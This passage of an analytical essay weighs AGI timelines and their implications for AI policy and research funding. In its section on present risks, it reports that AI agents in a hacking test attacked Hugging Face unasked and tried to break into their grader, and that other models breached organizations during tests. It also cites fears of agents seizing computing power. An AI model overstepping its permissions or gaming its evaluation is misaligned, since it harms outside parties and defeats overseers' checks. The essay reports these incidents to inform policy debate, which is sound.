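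In December 2025, however, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) did put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again and judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

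The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's October finding that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, from which they estimated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%.

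The forecast relies heavily on one uncertain assessment. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and it tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though companies had paused some of their work that year.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, thought in 2020 that AGI was about 50 years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Benjamin Todd reported that their forecast had moved to 2031 by early 2025. TechBullion gives 2033 for early 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The article misreports the result of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but its 2033 date is close to the October 2032 date shown on Metaculus's own list of AGI questions in July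 2026.

Hassabis's dates come from interviews. TechBullion reports that in early 2026 he gave AGI roughly a 50% chance by 2030, which falls between his December and autumn statements. He runs an AI laboratory, so he knows things outsiders don't, but his company also benefits when people expect AGI soon.

Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035, and within a year he and his colleagues were giving substantial odds to dates before 2028. Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign, since someone who always moves the same way should have moved further the first time. But revisions this large show that the evidence doesn't narrow the date much. Even the latest of these medians, 2035, was 37 years before the start of Ng's range.

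### Forecasts that were too early

Predictions about AI have a long history of failing to come true on time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

In 2016 Ford announced that it would have large numbers of fully autonomous cars in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. It later closed the business developing the technology. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. Waymo now runs driverless taxis, but only in certain cities.

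Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton was predicting the automation of an occupation from progress on one of its tasks. Software did become good at detecting particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also combine findings with a patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

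In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers made a similar correction. They predicted later dates than in the 2016 survey for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

Forecasts of AGI itself have also begun to fail. TechBullion notes that Musk predicted it by 2025 and then by 2026. Alan Thompson expected his countdown to AGI to finish in 2025.

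### Forecasts that were too late

Todd points out in his review of expert forecasts that researchers in the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after the survey closed, and it could already write many such programs. A year later, researchers still said 2025, although AI could arguably do the task by then. Todd thinks it certainly could by 2024. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year of trying, which makes the forecast look even more pessimistic.

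The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22 years, and to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in 27. Three years later, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If top journals would accept even a few of these results, the 22-year forecast was about 19 years too long.

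The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than the four hours Naam reads from it. More than 80% of the growth the median expert had expected in eight months appeared in less than three weeks. The model already existed when the survey began, so part of the surprise was about what Anthropic had and when METR would publish its result.

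The same experts expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. They allowed about eight months for the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and at least three years for it to grow from 3.4 to eight hours, though each increase is 1.2 doublings. So they either expected a severe slowdown in 2027 or did not compare their answers. Superforecasters said 2028, which is easier to reconcile with their forecast for 2026.

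Forecasting itself is another case. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would take one or two. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark. Its author, who works with a company that makes such systems, cautions that tournament results so far don't prove equality.

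### How to read the mixed record

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember forecasts that were badly wrong. A list of predictions fixed in advance is fairer. Seven years after the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier dates for three. They evidently came to think they had been too optimistic about most of these tasks, though comparing one set of forecasts with another doesn't show that the 2016 dates were wrong. Over the same period, they moved the HLMI date 14 years earlier.

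Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had also expected higher benchmark scores in 2025 than models achieved, but suggested that the group as a whole shouldn't change its views much as a result. The panel's underestimates in 2026 followed another group's overestimates for 2025.

Forecasts that set dates too early mostly concerned whole jobs or machines in the physical world, while those that set dates too late mostly concerned computer work whose results are easy to check. Ng's definition of AGI covers both, so the record on programming and mathematics is a reason to shorten part of his estimate, and the record on driving and radiology is a reason for caution about the rest.

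Simple programming arrived in as little as a fifth of the time the 2022 survey implied, and Simon's twenty-year forecast has still not come true after more than sixty years. If a fifty-year forecast were wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the actual time could be anywhere from 10 to 250 years.

No fifty-year forecast about LLM-era AI can be checked before the 2070s. There is also no long-range track record to rely on, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. AI forecasters have the same limitation, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as an open problem how well their skill carries over to less conventional questions.

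A long forecast is also much easier to refute than to confirm. If AGI arrived next year, Ng's estimate would be wrong, but each year without it adds only a little support. For example, if 2039 ended without AGI, someone who had held the panel's median forecast would raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives after 2072, or never, from 36% to 45%.

So far, people can score only forecasts about the next few years. These are relevant to the fifty-year question if forecasters disagree about how fast benchmarks will improve, and to some extent they do. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone who thinks benchmarks leave out much of what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still have a long timeline. Ng distrusts benchmarks for that reason, so the panel's underestimates in 2026 are stronger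 evidence against people who expected LLMs to stall than against him.

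## What a fifty- or hundred-year timeline would imply for policy

If AGI arrives between 2072 and 2122, no government now in office will have to decide how to control it. Laws written for it today would rest on guesses about machines that nobody knows how to build, and later legislators would have decades to write better laws. Governments could concentrate on how existing AI affects people, which is roughly what Ng wants.

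### Ng's programme

Ng thinks governments should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. In 2024 he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that the motor's maker can't foresee every use, so the law should regulate the bomb. California's governor vetoed the bill.

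The comparison works best when the harmful use takes a lot of skill that the technology doesn't provide. A motor is a small part of a bomb, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws may provide most of what a cyberattack requires.

Ng also defends open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Constantin, he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants. A trillion-dollar company can easily absorb compliance costs that could end a volunteer project. Ng has a stake in this debate because he runs a fund that starts companies building AI applications.

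He wants many more people to learn to use AI, which his education company teaches. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he worries that talk of imminent AGI leads high-school students to avoid certain fields and chief executives to choose projects that rely on AI that won't exist in time. He also fears that hype will inflate an investment bubble. Earlier collapses in expectations led to AI winters, years of reduced interest and funding. Another winter would delay useful applications and lengthen the path to AGI.

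His September 2026 dismissal of extinction warnings doesn't follow from his timeline. In 2023 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. With eight billion people alive, that means an expected loss of 800 lives, too few to justify much regulation. But his whole range for AGI's arrival falls within about a century of that estimate. If AGI has even a 50% chance of arriving in that time, his figure implies that its chance of causing extinction is less than one in 5 million. Someone could share his timeline and think the risk is 1%, which would make the expected loss 80 million lives.

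### AI as normal technology

The fullest account of a slow transition is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Kapoor and fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They don't forecast a date for AGI. Their argument is about what happens after someone invents a capability, and they say it would hold however fast AI methods improved.

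They divide the process into stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and as use spreads, organizations and laws change to suit them.

Safety is one of these limits. A tool for predicting sepsis from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Another limit is the time it takes to reorganize work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

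Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should try to reduce uncertainty about AI and build *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a stock-market crash in 2010, regulators added mechanisms that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting who may build powerful models, because such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan summarized the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion".

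The evidence on diffusion is mixed. Their essay cites an estimate that Americans used generative AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. A year later the figure was 5.7%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research cited in The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026). If the estimates are comparable, the share grew by at least 60% in a year, but it was still small.

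*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that gradual early effects don't make a technology normal. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions may be right, because restrictions could slow the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in response to a critic who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified limits on what companies can release. They replied that resilience doesn't require such limits, but acknowledged that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance is a serious practical weakness in their position, because a government that rejects restrictions and doesn't pay for resilience has neither protection.

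By November they were taking fast technical progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they announced a research organization that will study, among other things, whether AI can automate AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of social change. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still delay new medicines, so they want governments to look for ways to make trials faster.

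### Risks that don't wait for AGI

If AGI were fifty or a hundred years away, governments would have little reason yet to design an income system for a world without jobs, or to negotiate a treaty on who may own an AGI. The timeline matters much less for policies that address harms present systems can already cause.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. METR found that about 700 agents took part. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests. These models did not need to meet Ng's definition of AGI, or be able to learn to drive a truck, to break into organizations' systems without permission.

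Misuse and job losses don't require AGI, because a model only has to be good at one kind of attack to help a criminal, or good enough at one kind of work to replace employees. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that copywriters and translators have already lost a substantial number of jobs. Their argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement, according to a review of their essay in Jotwell, which covers new legal scholarship.

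### Fifty years or a hundred

If AGI arrives in 2072, as the fifty-year estimate implies, a student who was 18 in 2026 will be 64, and a child born in 2026 will be 46, with perhaps twenty years of work left. Pension schemes and schools are therefore already making commitments to people who may have to compete with AGI. If it arrives in 2122, as the hundred-year estimate implies, almost everyone now in education will have retired before it exists.

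The difference also affects how much governments should spend now. Economists usually discount future losses. At 3% a year, preventing a $1 billion loss is worth about $257 million in 2026 if the loss would occur in 2072, and about $59 million if it would occur in 2122. Slow diffusion would delay the losses further. If AGI arrived in 2072 and took forty years to change the economy, as electricity did, its main effects would come around 2112.

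Neither a fifty-year nor a hundred-year estimate is a reason for governments to choose a detailed plan for AGI today. If the estimate is fifty years, though, they would have reason to check every few years whether it still looks right, because some of the people affected are already making choices that are hard to reverse.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the dangerous period is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such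 a group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The evidence for his first reason is mixed. METR's October assessment found such an acceleration at Anthropic, but the Epoch index has stayed close to its earlier trend. His second reason doesn't depend on AGI, so Ng can't answer it by saying AGI is decades away.

Amodei proposed three steps:

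- Companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

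He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the risks from models that weak. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks.

*Should frontier AI development slow down?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed that development needed to slow down. The technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more to gain than its rivals if everyone slows down.

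The governments that would have to cooperate on a slowdown were hostile to it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A long timeline would weaken Trump's argument, because a country gains less from leading in 2027 if AGI is fifty years away and rivals have time to catch up.

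Verification is harder. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear explosions that other countries could detect, those in the air, under water and in space, and left out underground tests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) uses this history to argue that nobody can enforce a limit on AI self-improvement from outside, because a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only where a government or company lets them in.

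#### The November proposal

On 30 November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlined five principles for a law covering only the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) lists them:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
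2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Every leading developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
5. Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

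Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A waiting period would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose each generation of models takes four months and no work on the next one can happen during the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make each generation take six to seven months, so a milestone 28 months away would then be 42 to 49 months away. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models would continue working.

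Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety organization CivAI therefore considers the proposed periods too short. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which researches AI law, liked much of the essay but said Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, which contained none of these protections.

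### The cost of preparing for the wrong date

Governments have to choose policies before they know whose timeline is right. The table shows what they could lose in each case, where "soon" means AGI arrives within about fifteen years and "late" means it arrives in Ng's range.

| | AGI arrives soon | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Governments prepare for soon | Safety rules cost money and delay products. Governments can loosen the rules, but people who die waiting for a delayed medicine are a permanent loss. | Rules drive out small companies and open models, and students avoid careers that still exist. Governments can repeal the rules, but lost competitors and careers are hard to restore. |
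| Governments prepare for late | Regulators lack the staff, information and legal power to stop a dangerous model. They can hire people later, but may not be able to undo a loss of control or a mass-casualty attack. | Governments avoid most unnecessary costs. They can correct most mistakes in time, unless they also neglect the harms of existing AI. |

The bottom-left cell is the worst because the loss there could be both very large and permanent. This gives governments some reason to prepare for an early date even if they consider it unlikely. The top-right cell can also do lasting harm, because repealing a rule doesn't bring back the engineers and suppliers who left an industry decades earlier. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for preserving governments' options, acknowledges that calls to regulate speculative AI risks can resemble those that led to the overregulation of nuclear energy.

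Governments also lose credibility when they prepare for a date that keeps being pushed back. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* pointed out in 2025 that technology leaders were promising great advances within a few years, just as they had two years before. If governments act on such promises and the advances don't arrive, voters may ignore a later, correct warning.

Whether a particular measure is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on the date. Suppose a measure costs *C* whenever AGI arrives and prevents an expected loss of *L* if it arrives soon. It is worth adopting when the probability of an early arrival is greater than

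*C*/*L*.

If *L* is 20 (an invented figure), a reporting duty that costs 1 is worth having at any probability above 5%, while a long pause that costs 10 requires a probability above 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, which would be enough to justify the reporting duty but not the pause. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance by then and expects it in 2072 should reach the same conclusions.

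This calculation makes estimates of *L* look far more reliable than they are. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million would make the part of *L* that comes from extinction almost zero, although the harm from cyberattacks would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a good objection to using the formula to justify extreme measures, but not to cheap measures that would also help with ordinary accidents.

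This kind of reasoning is difficult to apply to open models because a government can later allow the release of a model it has restricted, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. But restrictions in one country protect less if similar models are available from another. Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* (2026) predicts that people will soon be able to run advanced Chinese models on cheaper hardware. Ng's case for openness is therefore strongest for models that add little to what is already available, and weakest for the first model with a dangerous new ability.

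### Rules that work on either timeline

Some policies are useful whether AGI takes five years or a hundred. LawAI supports giving governments more information and ability to act without committing them to a particular response now. It assumes, among other things, a "real possibility" of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within ten years. Only someone nearly certain of a long wait has to reject that assumption, so someone whose median estimate for AGI is 2072 can accept it.

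Reporting duties are one low-burden example. Regulators can't respond to an attack they don't know about. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would give leading developers 15 days to report serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026). Such reports will help companies fix faulty software even if AI stops improving, and they may reveal dangerous behaviour while the damage is still small if it improves quickly.

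Incident response also means deciding in advance who can disconnect a system, warn its victims and preserve the evidence. Hospitals and power companies need these plans for human attackers too, so money spent on them isn't wasted if autonomous agents turn out to be a minor threat.

A *capability trigger* applies a rule only when a model can do something specified in advance, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. Until then, developers pay for the tests but avoid the stricter duties. Those duties apply once a model has the capability, whether next year or in forty years, without a new debate about when AGI will arrive. Ng and Amodei could in principle agree on such a rule while expecting it to take effect at very different times.

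The European Union's AI Act already uses a version of this approach. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but its developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, so it covers the applications that Ng wants governments to focus on as well as the models he wants them to leave alone. Constantin notes that one passage of the Act lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks and major accidents.

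Training compute is easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to capability over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a result that once took 10²⁵ calculations takes 10²⁴ a little over two years later, so a developer can achieve it while staying far below a 10²⁵ threshold. Anthropic proposes starting from the same figure, with additional tests of revenue or research spending, but reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with measured capabilities.

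The reporting duty has gaps too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose. The Act defines serious incidents by their harm, such as death, serious property damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it may not have qualified as serious, even though it was an important warning. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, while agents can break out during internal tests. Amodei's proposal to require risk assessments before internal use would help close that gap.

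Capability triggers also depend on tests that may not be good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could give false reassurance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that audits will do much to constrain a company that wants to game them. Amodei's outline gives no numerical thresholds. Regulators can partly compensate for weak tests by setting triggers well below the capability level they fear, but this would also restrict some harmless models.

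The EU defines high impact relative to the most advanced models, so on a hundred-year timeline some models would always meet the trigger, even if AI stopped improving and people learned to use it safely. A fixed threshold for a particular dangerous ability would avoid this, but legislators would have to update it when they discovered new dangers.

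## What a fifty- or hundred-year timeline would imply for research

If AGI is fifty or a hundred years away, every model that companies are training today will be obsolete long before then. The methods researchers invent and the students they teach can contribute for much longer. Anyone who accepts Ng's timeline therefore has reason to put less money into larger versions of current models and more into basic research, which seeks new ways for machines to learn and reason even without a product in view.

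Scaling also gets cheaper over time. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year (an illustrative rate), a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $12 million in twenty years. Waiting helps less when a discovery is missing, because somebody still has to make it and later discoveries may depend on it. Companies still have good reason to build large models now, because they can sell them. That leaves much of the basic research to universities, governments and unusually patient investors.

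Nobody knows which new approach will work, so a long timeline also favours funding several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five approaches each have an independent 10% chance of producing a needed discovery. Funding all five gives a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. Putting all the money into one approach would be better only if that raised its chance of success above 41%. The advantage of funding several shrinks if the approaches share a weakness, as they might if all five rely on deep learning.

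### Chollet's lost years

Chollet thinks the field has lost much of its variety. In June 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was partly because OpenAI had ended the open publication of leading results, which had been normal until a few years earlier. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize with him, added that open sharing had produced the transformer and LLMs.

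Chollet's other reason was that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by attracting nearly all the new money and people. He called them an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He thought progress was faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI but they explored more directions.

Chollet didn't explain how he arrived at his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, and nobody can observe how the field would have developed without ChatGPT. People still quote the figure, including Afifi-Sabet (2026) in October, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. A delay of that size would be between 5% and 20% of Ng's fifty-to-hundred-year timeline.

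Results on Chollet's puzzles have since provided some evidence against him. In 2024 he said existing technology had reached a plateau, and Knoop expected the first version of ARC-AGI to take years to solve. Less than two years later, an LLM scored 98% on it. But Chollet had also predicted that a solution would combine deep learning with a search through possible programs. Reasoning models, which try and discard many lines of thought, arguably do something similar. He may have been right that the puzzles required new ideas, but the focus on LLMs may not have kept people from finding them.

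### LeCun's programme

LeCun left Meta in November 2025, after 12 years there, and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. By March the company had raised about $1 billion, which Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) describes as Europe's largest seed round. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The amount of video a child sees is weak support for this by itself, because each moment looks much like the one before, and the argument depends on how much a system can learn from that video.

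AMI's starting point is JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), LeCun's 2022 design. A JEPA network turns its input into a numerical summary, then predicts the summary of a missing or later part. A system that can also predict how an action would change the summary can compare possible actions and choose the one that brings it closest to a goal.

The evidence so far is modest. In December 2025, LeCun and several future AMI staff published VL-JEPA, a model that answers questions about images and video. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it matched the best slightly larger models on visual understanding while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn predictions into words. This efficiency gain on a small model is little evidence of whether JEPA can plan in an unfamiliar environment. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints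 from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but showed that current models remain brittle.

In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" and contrasted it with start-ups that can release a product in three months. A long timeline favours this kind of work, though LeCun's investors presumably hope for a return well before 2072.

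AMI is also a good argument against Chollet. The LLM boom brought money, people and tools into AI, and any successor to LLMs can use them. AMI raised its billion before it had a product or a research result of its own. Its investors include Nvidia, which has made large profits selling chips for LLMs, and many of AMI's leaders came from Meta. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying LLMs. Even Chollet expected a system that solved his puzzles to use parts of LLMs.

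If the number of people in AI has grown a thousandfold since 2015, even 1% of them working on other approaches would be ten times as many people as the whole field had then. So the boom could have reduced the share of research that goes to alternatives while greatly increasing the amount. The alternatives may still get too little, since AMI's entire seed round is about a tenth of what Todd expected a single leading training run to cost by 2028. They also depend on the boom continuing, because investors who lost heavily on LLMs might stop funding AI of any kind.

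The reply is weaker against Chollet's complaint about secrecy. AMI planned to release open-source code, but in September ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarized a TechCrunch report that companies like AMI were disclosing little about their progress. Research on a successor to LLMs could therefore receive the industry's money and still be kept secret.

### When to do safety research

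Success in basic research would bring AGI closer and leave less time to make it safe. A long timeline would give safety researchers more time but make it harder for them to know what to work on.

Ord examined this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He cited a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years.

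He named *nearsightedness* as the main reason to delay. Someone who spends ten years making a particular kind of AI safe may find that AGI works differently, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that another risk mattered more. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work much easier. The transformer was introduced in 2017, so a safety technique designed in 2014 for the leading neural networks of the time could easily have failed to apply to the systems that matter now.

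Over fifty or a hundred years, other kinds of AI could replace LLMs, and some current safety research might not apply to them. For example, researchers now look for signs of deception in the reasoning that an LLM writes out, but a JEPA-based system might plan without writing anything. LeCun says such systems would be controllable because "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" that people give them, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. If he is right, much current work on controlling LLMs would be irrelevant to these systems, but people would still have to choose safe goals. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list could do so by cancelling appointments. Theory about how to specify goals might therefore remain useful for longer than techniques for a particular kind of model.

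Ord also gave reasons to start some work early. Finding the right direction, training, and improving an organization all bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. Some early work can multiply later resources. He thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the movement had reached most of the people likely to join. Money can also be saved for later, because he expected invested funds to buy twice as much work after two or three decades.

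Work can also have *serial depth*, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can start. No number of builders can put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. In research, a student may need five years to become an independent scientist and then five more to train their own student. If each researcher trains one other every five years, a field of 100 grows to 1,600 in twenty years. If it starts ten years late, it reaches only 400 by the same date, and extra money in the last year can't make up much of the difference. Ord was least certain about this factor, because he didn't know how many years ahead such work has to begin.

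He thought specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. If these guesses are right, the choice of work could change the value of an early hour a hundredfold. He accepted one large exception, which is that a field may need some early technical research to find out whether a risk is real and to persuade serious scientists to join. One commenter went further, arguing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

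Ng's timeline is long enough to limit even the value of training researchers now. Most of today's doctoral students will be at or near retirement by 2072, so they would be preparing their successors to work on AGI rather than working on it themselves. Universities, professional standards and independent testing bodies can outlast any one career. Research on present models would still be useful for reducing the harm those models can already do, but it would be less likely to help make AGI safe.

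A short timeline reverses most of these priorities. If AGI is five years away, its design probably resembles that of current models, so researchers know roughly what they have to make safe. A new doctoral programme would barely have produced its first graduates by then. The useful work is on today's models and their likely successors. It includes developing better ways to monitor agents and writing plans that companies can carry out with techniques they already have.

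### Probability times leverage

Funders have to divide their money before they know which timeline is right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, proposes that they weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by their *leverage* in it, which is the difference their work would make if it happened.

Suppose a funder gives a short timeline a 30% chance and a long one 70%, and thinks work aimed at a short timeline would be three times as effective, if the timeline is short, as work aimed at a long timeline would be if it is long. These numbers and those in the examples below are invented. The short case gets a weight of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and the long case gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the short case deserves somewhat more funding even though it is less likely. If the multiplier is two, the short case's weight falls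 to 0.6, and the long case deserves more.

If *p* is the probability of a short timeline, the weights are equal when the multiplier is

(1 − *p*)/*p*.

A funder who gives the short case a 30% probability needs a multiplier above about 2.3 to favour it. At 10% the multiplier must exceed 9, and at 2% it must exceed 49. A funder who is almost certain of a long wait therefore needs a very large multiplier, but one who only thinks a long wait more likely may not.

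Much of the disagreement concerns the multiplier. People who favour short timelines point out that few others are preparing for them, so each additional researcher matters more, and that rapid progress makes AI more dangerous. But MacAskill and Taylor note that money, researchers and knowledge can grow before a later deadline. They estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large by 2045. A larger field leaves less for each newcomer to do, however, and governments may have taken over some of the work by then.

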